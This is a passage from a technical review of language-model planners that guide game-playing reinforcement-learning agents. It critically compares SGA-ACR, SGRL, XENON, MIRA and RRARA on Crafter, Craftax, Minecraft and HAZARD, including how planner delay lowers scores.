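Fan and colleagues compared SGA-ACR with two other systems that use language models, AdaRefiner and Causal-aware LLMs, and with reinforcement-learning methods that use none. All three language-model systems used Qwen3-8B. The highest-scoring method without a language model was PPO, a standard training algorithm, with a large image-processing network. Another, DreamerV3, learns a model of the game and trains its policy inside that model.

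| Method | Steps | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA-ACR | 1 million | 17.6 | 11.1 |
| PPO with large network | 1 million | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| DreamerV3 | 1 million | 14.5 | 11.7 |
| AdaRefiner | 1 million | 14.3 | 10.1 |
| Causal-aware LLMs | 1 million | 13.2 | 10.3 |
| SGA-ACR | 5 million | 29.6 | 13.3 |
| Causal-aware LLMs | 5 million | 27.7 | 12.7 |
| AdaRefiner | 5 million | 26.8 | 12.5 |

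The reported 13.5% improvement of SGA-ACR over PPO is the average of an 18% gain in score and a 9% gain in reward. The percentages for the other comparisons fit the same averaging. The raw numbers are easier to interpret, and they show that DreamerV3 earned more reward than SGA-ACR after one million steps. At five million steps the table has no plain reinforcement-learning baseline, so the 29.6 reveals little about what the planner contributed.

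A fair comparison depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The large PPO network comes from *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (Moon, Yeom and colleagues, 2023), which raised PPO's score from 8.17 to 15.60, averaged over ten runs, by enlarging the network and normalising some of its internal values. Zhang and Lu had compared AdaRefiner's 15.8 with a PPO score of 4.6 from Hafner's original paper, which made the improvement look huge. Against the better PPO the advantage almost disappears, even though the scoring favoured AdaRefiner. Zhang and Lu tested their agent after training, while Moon and colleagues also counted early episodes, when the agent was still playing badly.

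Fan and colleagues chose the right baseline. Their executor follows the PPO design of Moon and colleagues, with a small extra network for the plan, so a bigger image network does not explain the lead of 2.7 points. But SGA-ACR has information that a plain agent lacks. Its planner receives a written inventory and a list of missing achievements, and the planner's graph comes from the game's code. A plain agent has to read its inventory from pixels and discover the rules by playing. Hafner lists exact inventory and achievement counts among the data that an agent must not observe.

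Moon and colleagues also reported a stronger method that is missing from Fan and colleagues' table. It trains the executor's network to predict which achievement the agent will unlock next, using only episodes the agent has already played. With this addition, PPO scored 21.79 and earned a reward of 12.60 after one million steps, both well above SGA-ACR's results. A version with one million parameters still scored 17.07. The method uses no language model and no list of achievements, so in Crafter an executor can learn much of what SGA-ACR's planner supplies.

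All these numbers measure how quickly an agent learns from limited practice. With enough practice, agents can nearly solve Crafter. In *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) trained experts for ten billion steps in a faster version of the game, which took about ten hours on one graphics card. The experts received the game's internal state instead of images and scored 97.3.

### A weak planner can be worse than none

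Fan and colleagues removed or weakened parts of SGA-ACR one at a time and trained each version for one million steps. The table below ranks these versions alongside plain PPO.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 17.6 |
| No success rates for the planner | 16.8 |
| Refiner rewrites every plan | 16.7 |
| No notes on objects | 16.4 |
| No bonus for subgoals | 16.1 |
| Unstructured text passages instead of graph and notes | 15.8 |
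| One call writes the plan, with all the knowledge | 15.4 |
| No refiner | 15.3 |
| *Plain PPO, no planner* | 14.9 |
| No graph | 14.8 |
| Random choice among the actor's candidates | 14.0 |
| No critic | 13.9 |
| No knowledge of the game | 13.1 |

Four weakened versions of the planner did worse than no planner. The version that chose among plans at random is the most informative, because its plans came from an actor that had the full graph and the notes. Plausible plans from a well-informed model helped only when something selected the better ones.

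The differences are small compared with the spread between runs. Most standard deviations lie between 1 and 1.8 points, so a score of 14.0 is not reliably worse than 14.9. If Moon and colleagues' PPO result of 15.60 is the better estimate of the baseline, the single-call version and the version without a refiner also score below PPO. The safest reading is that a mediocre planner doesn't help and may do some harm. Harm is plausible because the bonus rewards the planner's bad subgoals as well as its good ones, and the policy has to handle an extra input that carries little useful information.

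The planner's size mattered less than its design. Fan and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 32 and 235 billion parameters and got about the same result from SGA-ACR, while AdaRefiner and Causal-aware LLMs improved with bigger models. They attribute this to the graph, which supplies knowledge that the other systems have to get from the language model. The result also suggests that, once the graph is in place, the executor is the main limit on performance.

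### Subgoals that the game does not allow

The critic is meant to catch infeasible subgoals, but it makes mistakes. In one example that Fan and colleagues present to demonstrate accurate planning, the top-ranked plan is to collect stone, make a stone pickaxe and make a stone sword. The critic marks both tools as infeasible until the player places a table, but then approves the plan without changes. In the same output, it marks collecting stone as infeasible for lack of a pickaxe, with a note in brackets that the player already has one.

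The refiner can also spoil a good plan, which is why the critic decides whether to use the refiner. In a test without that decision, the best candidate plan was to place a table, collect stone and make a stone pickaxe. The refiner replaced the table with a furnace, but the pickaxe requires a table.

Such errors do less harm in SGA-ACR than they would in a system that runs only what the plan names, because the executor still receives the game's own reward and can place a table even if no plan includes one. An error can still leave the executor without useful guidance for up to 100 steps.

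A planner without the source code needs some other way to learn what is possible. In *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked a seven-billion-parameter model which items in Minecraft require which others. Its answers left out real requirements and included items that do not exist. When told that a step had failed and asked to correct itself, the model often repeated the error.

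XENON therefore keeps the memory of failures outside the model. For each item, it counts how often mining, crafting and smelting have succeeded or failed. Once an action's failures exceed its successes by two, XENON deletes it from the options in the prompt, so the model cannot choose it again. If all three actions have been deleted, XENON treats its list of required materials as wrong, takes a new list from similar items it has already obtained, and restarts the counts.

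Lee and colleagues tested this in a text version of Minecraft with an executor that never fails, measuring the share of 67 items whose requirements the system had learned correctly. With the normal rules, XENON reached 0.97, and a variant in which the model corrected its own choice of action reached 0.93. They then changed which actions produced certain items, so that the model's knowledge of Minecraft was wrong. XENON stayed at 0.97, but the self-correcting variant fell to 0.12, the same as a variant with no correction of actions, so reminding the model of its failures did little when they contradicted what it had learned before.

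XENON's inference depends on its executor, because a weak executor makes even valid actions fail. In the full 3D game, XENON succeeded on 75% of attempts at items made with redstone (a material for circuits) when the researchers supplied the correct requirements, but on none when it had to learn them. For items it keeps failing to make, XENON falls back on gathering a stock of every known material, which the executor could not do.

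SGA-ACR's success rates are a similar but weaker form of memory. A subgoal may have a low rate because it was impossible at the time, because the executor lacked the skill, or because the executor was doing something else. The rate also combines attempts from every situation. Favouring subgoals with high rates could even leave the executor with little practice on difficult ones.

Causal-aware LLMs, the other planner system in the comparison, directly tests the cause-and-effect links its language model proposes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-aware Large Language Models*, had the model extract these links, including the false one that trees lead to stone, from descriptions of Crafter. To test whether trees give wood, they put trees around a trained agent in a separate copy of the game, let it chop one and checked whether its wood increased. This requires a purpose-built test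 environment, while SGA-ACR requires a description of the rules in advance, which Fan and colleagues name as its main limitation.

### Does the policy follow the plan?

Fan and colleagues did not measure how often the executor did what the plan specified. They conclude that without the bonus the agent's decisions do not align with the plan, because that version scored 16.1 instead of 17.6. But the score counts achievements, so a higher score does not show that the executor follows the plan. They also show frames from episodes in which the plan was to make wood or stone tools. The agent gathers wood, places a table and crafts the tools in a sensible order, but the game forces that order on any agent that makes tools.

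AdaRefiner's evidence is similarly ambiguous. Its comprehension score rose during training, which Zhang and Lu interpret as the agent's growing understanding. But the system also adapts its advice to the agent, so the score would also rise if the planner learned to suggest what the agent was already going to do. In a sample of 500, the researchers judged that 12.8% of the guidance lacked common sense, compared with 21.4% of the agent's actions, so the agent was evidently not just carrying out instructions.

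A direct test would keep the situation fixed and change only the instruction. Park and colleagues came close with an executor trained to imitate their experts. In each Crafter episode, they gave it the materials for one item, the item's name and ten steps to make it. For a stone sword, for example, it started with three pieces of wood and one of stone. Across 100 episodes for each of six tasks, it succeeded almost every time, while a version of the policy that received no instructions did much worse, especially with furnaces and stone tools.

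The researchers then gave the instruction-following executor longer tasks that started from an empty inventory. When they named only the final goal, it never made an iron pickaxe within 300 steps. When a planner supplied the intermediate steps, the executor succeeded in 44% of episodes. With the same planner but a language model choosing the individual actions, the success rate was only 5%, so the planner's value depended on an executor that could carry out its subgoals.

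The 44% came from a hand-written heuristic planner. A 27-billion-parameter language model in its place reached 22% on the iron pickaxe, 41% on the iron sword against the heuristic's 46%, and the same 7% on the diamond. Some of its plans followed Minecraft conventions and misused Crafter's tables and furnaces, which stay where the player puts them. Fan and colleagues did not compare their three language-model roles with a simple rule that picks the next feasible subgoal from the same graph, so it is unclear how much of SGA-ACR's gain requires a language model during play, once a language model has extracted the graph.

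## SGRL: a program written once that sets the subgoals

SGA-ACR needs at least 100,000 calls to its language model over five million steps of Crafter, because the model writes every plan from scratch. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces SGRL ("Structured Goal-guided Reinforcement Learning"), in which the language model instead writes a program that does the planning. The program runs at every step, and SGRL calls the model again only to adjust some numbers in the program and to list which actions suit which goal.

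### From a table of rules to a planner

Qi and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write the program in three rounds. The model designed the program, then implemented it in full in Python, then reviewed its own code, labeling it good or bad and rewriting it if necessary. The prompt contains the rules of the game, including the tool each resource requires, the materials for each item and the names of all 22 achievements. The model's task is therefore closer to translating a rule table into code than to recalling facts about the game. The experiments don't include a goal program written by a person, so they can't show how much of the result depends on a language model.

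At each step, the program receives a state description that lists the kinds of object in view, the inventory, and levels such as health and thirst. It returns three goals with weights that add up to 1. These go into the executor's input through a sentence encoder, as in SGA-ACR. Every two million steps, the language model receives the program and a record of what the agent has been doing, and it may change only the weights in the code. A run of five million steps includes two revisions.

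The program almost entirely removes the latency problem. It always sets goals from the current state, so they are never stale, and the game does not have to pause for a model's answer. The weights can be two million steps old, but they only express general priorities.

An early version, CodeGoal, only passed the program's goals to the executor and had no mechanism to make the executor use them. It showed little benefit in the first two million steps and was slow to reach difficult achievements such as collecting a diamond. SGRL adds the adjustable weights and an action mask.

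### A mask that tightens and then disappears

Action masks usually remove moves that the rules forbid. Designers write them by hand or train a model to produce them, as *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) explains. SGRL's mask is more restrictive because it also removes legal actions that don't serve the current goals.

To build the mask, SGRL gives a second model, DeepSeek-V3, a goal and the game's 17 actions, and the model picks the actions that could help. For "mine iron" these are the four movements and "do", the general action for hitting or collecting whatever the player faces. SGRL stores the answer, so it queries the model only the first time a goal comes up. The mask allows any action picked for at least one of the three current goals.

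Suppose the goals are to mine iron, make a stone pickaxe and attack a cow. The mask leaves six actions: the four movements, "do" and "make stone pickaxe". An untrained executor that picks at random now tries to craft the pickaxe on one step in 6 instead of one in 17. In this game an impossible action only wastes a step, so the mask mainly saves steps. It doesn't make the executor try the remaining actions evenly. *VAM* (2026), which trains language models on chess positions, deals with this by deleting moves the model has already tried and sampling again.

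The stored mask depends on the goal and not on the state, so it can block an action the executor needs. For making a stone pickaxe, the example in SGRL's prompt allows only movement and the crafting action. The player must be near a table to craft the pickaxe, so if there is no table nearby, the executor is stuck until another goal allows it to place one.

Qi and colleagues expected the model to make mistakes of this kind, so they loosen the mask with a relaxation coefficient ξ. At each step, every action outside the mask gets back in with probability ξ. If x is the share of training completed, then

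ξ = ½[1 + cos(πx/0.4)] for x below 0.4

ξ = ½[1 − cos(π(x − 0.4)/0.4)] for x from 0.4 to 0.8

and ξ = 1 after that. With the three goals above, the schedule works out as follows:

| Share of training completed | ξ | Actions open, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 17 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| 40% | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| 80% to 100% | 1 | 17 |

The planner restricts the executor most in the middle of training. At the start the executor can take any action, and in the last fifth of training it can do so again, though it still receives the goals as input. The finished agent therefore needs the goal program but not the masks.

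### The comparison on Craftax-Classic

The main tests used Craftax-Classic, a fast rewrite of Crafter that Matthews, Beukman and colleagues introduced in *Craftax* (2024). Qi and colleagues trained every method for five million steps and averaged five runs. The last column below is calculated from the speeds they report.

| Method | Score | Reward | Steps per second | Time for 5 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
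| SGRL | 33.8 | 13.0 | 1,850 | 45 minutes |
| AdaRefiner | 28.5 | 12.3 | 30 | 46 hours |
| ELLM | 28.4 | 12.2 | 90 | 15 hours |
| PPO | 24.8 | 11.9 | 13,530 | 6 minutes |

SGRL was also the only one of the four to collect a diamond within five million steps.

To save time and money, Qi and colleagues limited ELLM and AdaRefiner to one query every 200 steps. ELLM is designed to get suggestions that fit the current situation at every step, so the limit changes the method, and ELLM's score of 28.4 may understate what it can do. The limit seems to have hurt AdaRefiner less, since its earlier scores on the original Crafter were no higher. Both systems would have been even slower without the limit.

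PPO's speed changes the comparison more. In Qi and colleagues' setup, PPO could take about 37 million steps in the 45 minutes that SGRL needs for five million. Matthews and colleagues ran PPO about 24 times as fast, completing a billion steps in 51 minutes on one graphics card, and it earned around 90% of the maximum reward. SGRL's 13.0 is about 60% of the 22 points available for achievements. For someone who only wants a good Craftax-Classic agent within an hour, plain PPO is the better choice.

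SGRL makes more sense where each environment step takes a lot of time or computation. The original Crafter is slow enough that SGRL's extra computation slows training only slightly, from PPO's 120 steps per second to about 100. After five million steps, SGRL scored 30.5 and PPO 18.5. SGA-ACR scored 29.6 at the same point in Fan and colleagues' experiments. The two papers' setups differ, so the one-point gap means little, but SGRL made a tiny fraction as many model calls as SGA-ACR.

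### A strict mask helps early and costs later

Qi and colleagues also removed or changed parts of SGRL and scored each version at five and ten million steps.

| Version | 5 million steps | 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Complete SGRL | 33.8 | 43.9 |
| Strict mask throughout | 34.2 | 38.5 |
| No mask | 30.9 | 40.0 |
| No weights on the goals | 30.4 | 35.3 |

At five million steps, the strict and relaxed masks performed about equally well, and both beat having no mask. By ten million steps, the strict mask had fallen 1.5 points behind no mask. That gap is smaller than the spread between runs, about 2 points, so it is weak evidence that the strict mask does harm. The loss of its early benefit is clearer. The relaxed mask's 3.9-point lead over no mask is more convincing.

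Removing the weights hurt performance more than removing the mask did. Without the weights, the planner first set collecting a diamond as a goal after nine million steps. The complete system gave diamonds a small weight much earlier, which Qi and colleagues suspect drove its success. If so, the effect must have come through the executor's input, because the mask ignores the weights. The mask would also rarely have blocked mining a diamond, which uses the same "do" action as mining iron.

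The best shape for the schedule is less certain. Qi and colleagues tried a linear schedule that starts strict and loosens steadily. It led early and then levelled off, which they attribute to restricting exploration too soon. That explanation doesn't fit the formula, which restricts exploration less as training goes on. An exponential schedule, which loosens fastest at the start, was the only one of the four that never produced a diamond within ten million steps.

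SGRL's successes are also hard to link to particular settings of the mask, because the mask's schedule depends on the planned length of the run, and the paper lists both five million and ten million steps among its settings. SGRL's first diamonds came at about 3.7 million steps. At that point, ξ is about 0.95 in a five-million-step run, where the mask has almost gone, and about 0.01 in a ten-million-step run, where the mask is nearly strict.

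### Why a planner's advice needs exploration

*From Words to Actions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical argument against always following the planner. In its setup, a language model (the planner) chooses subgoals, an executor with fixed skills carries them out, and a reporter describes the result in words. The planner doesn't know which of N candidate worlds it is in. A world covers both the environment and how well the executor performs each subgoal. The planner's prompt includes the history of earlier episodes.

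The analysis first assumes that the language model has learned its training data perfectly and that this data contains expert subgoals for every candidate world. Under these assumptions, the model's advice is provably an average of the experts' policies, weighted by how probable each world is given the history. The model therefore imitates the experts sensibly, but nothing leads it to suggest a subgoal just to gain information.

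The example has two subgoals. The safe one always earns 0.5. The risky one always earns 1 in one of N possible worlds. In the others it earns 1 less than half the time and otherwise nothing, so the safe subgoal is better there. Suppose the planner is in the world where the risky subgoal always earns 1. It starts with equal probability on all N worlds, so it proposes the risky subgoal with probability 1/N. The safe subgoal has the same result in every world, so choosing it gives no information and the probability stays at 1/N.

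The chance that the planner never tries the risky subgoal in T episodes is (1 − 1/N)ᵀ, and each of those episodes loses 0.5. The *regret*, the total reward lost compared with the best planner, is therefore at least

0.5 T (1 − 1/N)ᵀ

With 100 worlds and 100 episodes, the formula gives a loss of about 18, out of a maximum of 50. If the number of worlds grows with the number of episodes, the loss grows in proportion to T. With only ten worlds, the formula gives practically zero, because the planner would almost certainly try the risky subgoal by chance within 100 episodes. The result is a worst case for a planner with very many possibilities to rule out.

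He and colleagues' remedy is to follow a separate exploration policy in a randomly chosen fraction ε of episodes. More exploration wastes more episodes but identifies the world sooner. If an episode contains n subgoals, exploring costs up to nTε. The remaining uncertainty costs about n²K/(ηε), where K is a logarithmic factor that grows slowly with N, and η measures how differently any two worlds behave under the exploration policy. The two costs are equal when

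ε = √(nK/(ηT))

and the regret is then at most about n^(3/2) √(TK/η). Four times as many episodes cost only twice as much in total, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The published pseudocode has the two branches the wrong way round and would explore in most episodes. The proof uses the version described here.

The guarantee requires that the exploration policy can tell every pair of worlds apart, that no world is negligibly unlikely at the outset, and that the number of episodes does not exceed the number in each training sample. Because of the first condition, the guarantee isn't useful in He and colleagues' own example, where neighbouring worlds differ by only 0.5/N in the chance that the risky subgoal gives a reward. This makes η at most about 1/(8N²). For 100 worlds and 100 episodes, √(T/η) alone is about 2,800, but the planner cannot lose more than 50. Exploration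 would still work, although the theorem doesn't prove it, because the other 99 worlds share the same best subgoal and the planner doesn't need to distinguish them.

When the language model is imperfect, He and colleagues' bound has an extra term proportional to T times the model's error. Exploration removes the loss caused by not knowing the environment, but the bound still allows a steady loss from a badly trained planner.

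SGRL partly reverses this setup, because its executor learns and its planner's code is fixed. The theorem therefore doesn't justify the mask schedule, but a strict mask creates a similar problem. If it blocks a useful action, the executor never collects the experience that would show the action's value. Under the theory, a little exploration would continue throughout the run, whereas SGRL nearly eliminates it around 40% of the way through.

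### When the stored guidance runs out

SGRL cannot respond to situations its program does not cover. The two-million-step revisions can lower the weight of a bad goal but cannot add a new branch to the program. If the game's rules differed from the table in the prompt, the program would keep setting goals based on the wrong materials. The state description also names the objects in view but not their positions, so the program cannot distinguish a zombie beside the player from one at the edge of the screen.

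Nourzad and Joe-Wong's MIRA also keeps model calls low by storing guidance, but it has a rule for detecting when the stored guidance no longer helps. Before training, a language model answers a handful of prompts with subgoals and short sequences of moves. MIRA stores these in a *memory graph* and adds the agent's own best sequences during training. Each of the agent's moves gets a utility score based on how closely it matches a stored sequence. A match in position, direction and action counts 1, a match in position and action counts 0.7, and weaker matches count less. MIRA multiplies this number by its confidence in the sequence, by an estimate of the sequence's reward, and by how closely the agent's subgoal matches the stored one.

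PPO learns from the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better an action was than the policy's usual choice. MIRA adds the utility score to this estimate and leaves the reward unchanged. The weight on the score shrinks to zero during training, much as SGRL's mask disappears, so bad advice should not affect the final policy.

When the utility stays at or near zero for several episodes in a row, MIRA queries the model again. It asks for several answers and keeps only the suggestions that enough of them share. Nourzad and Joe-Wong tested how much these extra queries matter on DoorKey, the MiniGrid task with a key and a locked door. All MIRA versions started with the same stored guidance.

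| Version | Final return |
|---|---|
| PPO without guidance | 0.009 |
| Stored guidance only | 0.295 |
| Up to 10 further queries | 0.902 |
| Up to 20 further queries | 0.910 |

Ten well-timed queries tripled the return, which suggests that guidance written entirely in advance can fall far short of the achievable return even on a small, familiar task. Ten more queries mostly made learning faster. In a harder version with distracting objects, MIRA used about 30 queries and matched the final return of LLM4Teach, which trains the executor to copy a language model's choices and needed more than 500. Both results come from small grid worlds. MIRA also compares positions on the grid, so a stored sequence is useful only in a layout it fits.

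Another remedy is to let the model rewrite the code. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (Gallego, 2026), coding agents based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the complete policy, including the executor, as a C program that makes no model calls while it plays. It plays the full Craftax, which has nine floors and a final boss. Matthews and colleagues found in 2024 that existing reinforcement-learning methods made little progress on this game.

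When the agents saw only the results of whole episodes, their program reached the last floor in 0.29% of 2,048 new worlds. Gallego then gave them more specific feedback, such as how often the program got from each floor to the next, and let them restart the game from saved positions to compare two versions of the code. The final program reached the last floor in 50.49% of worlds and defeated the boss in 28%. The agents generated 11.8 million output tokens to reach this result.

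These experiments also revealed a problem for planners that judge subgoals by whether the executor completes them. Across the agents' edits, improvements in reaching the next floor tended to go with a lower chance of reaching the last one. Gallego's explanation is that a subgoal's value depends on the state in which it leaves the player. In an illustrative case, one version of a subgoal succeeds 90% of the time but leaves the player so weak that only 20% of those successes lead to victory, or 18% overall. Another succeeds 80% of the time but leaves the player well supplied, so 50% of its successes lead to victory, or 40% overall. A planner that favours subgoals with high success rates, as SGA-ACR's is supposed to, would wrongly choose the first version.

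## HAZARD: what happens when the world does not wait for the planner

SGA-ACR's game pauses while its planner generates a plan, and most simulators in this field hide the planner's delay in the same way. *AgenticCache* (2026), which proposes a method for reusing plans, reports that language-model planning queries take up over 70% of an agent's running time on several benchmarks. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured how scores change when the simulator keeps running during planning. The paper first appeared in June 2025 and was later revised to include newer models.

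### A rescue in a changing world

The tests used HAZARD, a set of simulated disasters that Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *HAZARD Challenge*. A humanoid agent must save certain objects, such as bags and hairbrushes, from a burning room, a flooding room or a windy street. Fire spreads across the floor and heats objects until they ignite. Water damages objects that are not waterproof and carries light ones away, and wind blows objects down the road. Each object is worth 5 or 1 at the start, and damage halves its value. The *value rate* is the value the agent rescues divided by the total value at the start, so 1 is a perfect score.

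The language model chooses among a few high-level actions: walk to a particular object, pick it up, drop it in a bag or cart, or look around. Path-finding code turns "walk to the bag" into individual steps. The model receives a text listing each object's distance, value and temperature or water level, along with earlier readings. At 30 frames per second, an episode lasts up to 1,500 frames (50 seconds) in the fire and flood scenes and 3,000 frames (100 seconds) in the wind scenes.

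### Turning thinking time into frames

Zheng and colleagues time each decision and then advance the simulator by

F = ⌈t × 30⌉

frames, where t is the decision time in seconds and the brackets mean rounding up. GPT-4 took 5.46 seconds on average, and 5.46 × 30 = 163.8, so a typical decision costs 164 frames. The agent stands still during those frames while the fire spreads, and then carries out a decision based on the scene as it was before them. Nine such decisions would use 1,476 of the 1,500 frames in a fire scene and leave less than a second for moving.

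The table compares value rates with a frozen clock and a running clock. The averages cover all three disasters, and the number of actions is for the running clock.

| Agent | Seconds per decision | Actions per episode | Fire, frozen | Fire, running | Average, frozen | Average, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.05 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5 | 4.00 | 9 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
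| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 9.83 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 | 5.46 | 7 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Tree search | 4.30 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.94 | 6 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.54 | 11 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 14.36 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.00 | 26 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Greedy (nearest object) | 0.14 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

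Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest average with the clock frozen, but it loses 0.41 when the clock runs and falls near the bottom. GPT-3.5 loses only 0.12 and takes the lead. The rule-based agent picks a target and fetches it without deliberating. It loses nothing, rises from ninth place to third, and ties with GPT-5 in the fire scenes. Slow decisions also hurt methods that use no language model. Tree search, which tries out sequences of actions in a rough model of the task, loses 0.29, as much as GPT-4.

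GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning effort, so 4 seconds is probably close to its fastest possible time. Most of the models ran on remote servers, whose speed varies with load, so repeating the experiment could give somewhat different times.

### Fewer actions and older plans

Slow thinking leaves the agent with fewer actions and bases each one on an out-of-date description. Zheng and colleagues did not measure the two effects separately, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how much the lost actions matter. The average episode lasts about 53 seconds, and carrying out an action takes every agent about 2 seconds (2.1 for GPT-4). An agent that decides instantly gets about 25 actions, while GPT-4, which takes 5.46 seconds to decide, gets 53/(5.46 + 2.1), or about 7. A rescue takes at least three actions (walk, pick up, drop), so GPT-4 has time to save about two objects and Claude 3.7 Sonnet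 about one, however good their plans are.

GPT-4 thus keeps 28% of its possible actions and 35% of the value it gets with the clock frozen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet keeps about 16% of its actions and 15% of its value. The lost actions alone could account for most of the lost value. But an agent that fetches the most valuable objects first should lose a smaller share of value than of actions, so outdated plans may well cause part of the loss.

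The wind scenes offer a hint of this. They allow twice as many frames as the others, yet GPT-4 kept only a fifth of its value there (0.20 fell to 0.04), compared with almost a third in the fire scenes. Zhou and colleagues had already seen a model choose the nearest object, a backpack 14 metres away, which the wind then carried off faster than the agent could follow. The clock was frozen while the model was thinking, and several seconds of delay would make such a chase harder.

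*RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects in a simulated city where an agent walks to a destination among pedestrians and vehicles. The study tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on the same 36 crowded routes with a frozen and a running clock. Collisions rose from 3.3 per route with the frozen clock to 40.7 with the running clock. Of those 40.7, 34.3 happened while the agent was waiting for the model. The other 6.4 happened during movement, when an old view of the scene does harm, up from 3.3 with the frozen clock. The clock was not the only difference between the two conditions, because the instructions for the running clock also encouraged shorter moves in busy scenes.

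The agents reached their destination about equally often in both conditions (91.3% frozen, 94.1% running), so measuring only arrivals would have missed the problem. Raising the models' reasoning effort above the default made things worse overall. Collisions during movement fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9, but collisions during waiting rose from 34.3 to 56.1.

### Cached subgoals, a staleness score and a background check

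Zheng and colleagues' remedy is RRARA, the "Rapid-Reflex Async-Reflect Agent". Its full version has three parts:

1. A planner answers a single query with an ordered list of objects. Each entry stands for a subgoal of three actions: walk to the object, pick it up and drop it in a safe place. The executor works through the stored list without asking again.
2. Ordinary code compares the current state with the state at the time of planning and computes a *staleness score*. When the score reaches a threshold of 0.6, the system discards the list and queries the planner for a new one.
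3. While the agent is moving, a language model in the background, the *reflector*, receives the current action and a fresh state description. It either approves the action or names a better target. The agent carries on in the meantime.

The staleness score is a weighted sum:

Stale = λ_T S_T + λ_A S_A + λ_O S_O + λ_H S_H

S_T reflects the time since the plan was made, S_A how far the agent has moved, S_O how much the objects have changed and S_H how much the temperature or water level has changed across the map. For S_O, the code checks whether each object's visibility, position or rescued status has changed, and gives each object a weight of 1 + βv, where v is its value. Suppose β = 1 and a scene has two objects worth 5 and three worth 1. The weights are 6, 6, 2, 2 and 2, for a total of 18. If one of the objects worth 5 moves, S_O is 6/18, or 0.33. If one of the others moves, S_O is 2/18,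 or 0.11.

Zheng and colleagues give the threshold but not the four weights λ. If each were 0.25, S_O could add at most 0.25 to the score, even if every object had moved. The planner's next target could then float away without triggering a new plan, unless the other three terms were also high. The score also rises when the plan is going well, because time passes, the agent moves and every rescued object counts as a change. It measures how much the world has changed, which is only a rough guide to whether the plan still works. The reflector can catch some of what the score misses, because it checks the current target directly.

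| Version | Seconds of waiting per decision | Actions per episode | Average value rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.00 | 26 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5, queried before every action | 2.54 | 11 | 0.25 |
| The same after training on 1,000 examples | – | – | 0.35 |
| Rules with the reflector | 0.00 | 27 | 0.37 |
| Cached subgoals | 0.40 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Cached subgoals with the reflector | 0.38 | 25 | 0.44 |

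The full RRARA system scores 0.44, compared with 0.25 for the best plain language-model agent, and almost matches GPT-4's score when the world paused while it planned. But RRARA uses a version of GPT-3.5 trained on 1,000 example plans from GPT-5. With that training, GPT-3.5 scores 0.35 even when the agent stops for every decision, so only about half of the gain over 0.25 comes from RRARA's design.

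Caching does more than the reflector. It cuts the waiting to about 8 seconds per episode, roughly the time of three GPT-3.5 queries. Adding the reflector to the cached plans raises the value rate by only 0.04, and that gain is uncertain because the test covers 25 scenes per disaster and the tables give no spread. The zero seconds of waiting for the rules with the reflector leave out background computation, which still costs money.

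A stored list also keeps the agent committed to its targets. In one fire scene with objects worth 13 in total, GPT-5 kept changing its target and lost time, while an agent following the cached plan went for the valuable objects first and earned 8.5. But following the plan rigidly made the agent neglect nearby objects. With the reflector, it picked up a low-value object close by before crossing the room.

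### The executor and the waiting agent

RRARA's executor uses rules and path-finding, not reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues suggest that any fast, reliable policy could replace it, but they did not test one. Their results concern the timing of the guidance and do not show whether a learned policy would follow it.

Zhou and colleagues trained a policy for HAZARD with PPO. In the version where agents must detect the objects themselves, as Zheng and colleagues' agents do, it averaged 0.29 with the clock frozen during decisions. A small network decides almost instantly, so the policy would probably score nearly as well with the clock running. If so, it would beat every plain language-model agent in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, though not RRARA. Zheng and colleagues do not include it in their tables.

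The test also assumes that the agent stands still while it waits, which the researchers list as a limitation. The assumption is mild in HAZARD because the fire, water and wind do not affect the agent in the default setting, so the agent loses only time and objects by waiting.

In *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent keeps following its last instruction while the model computes its response. If Mario is running, he keeps running, possibly into an enemy. Pan and colleagues distinguish the response time from the *action age*, the time from observing the state to the action taking effect, which also includes any wait for the game's next update. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe in the board state given to the model. But the answer took 824 milliseconds and the game updated every 667, so the snake had already moved down a row when it turned left, and it died.

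GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response, while Jev, a model that only scores a list of given choices, took about half a second. GPT-6.1 Sol did better in five of six types of game when the clock was frozen, but with the clock running it scored 1.51 out of 100 and Jev scored 13.51. Both scores are low, so speed alone is not enough either.

Researchers rarely specify what a robot does while its model reasons, according to the survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026). The survey recommends that evaluations report whether the simulator pauses and how old the observation used for each action is.

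### Real-Time Reasoning Gym: tokens as a clock

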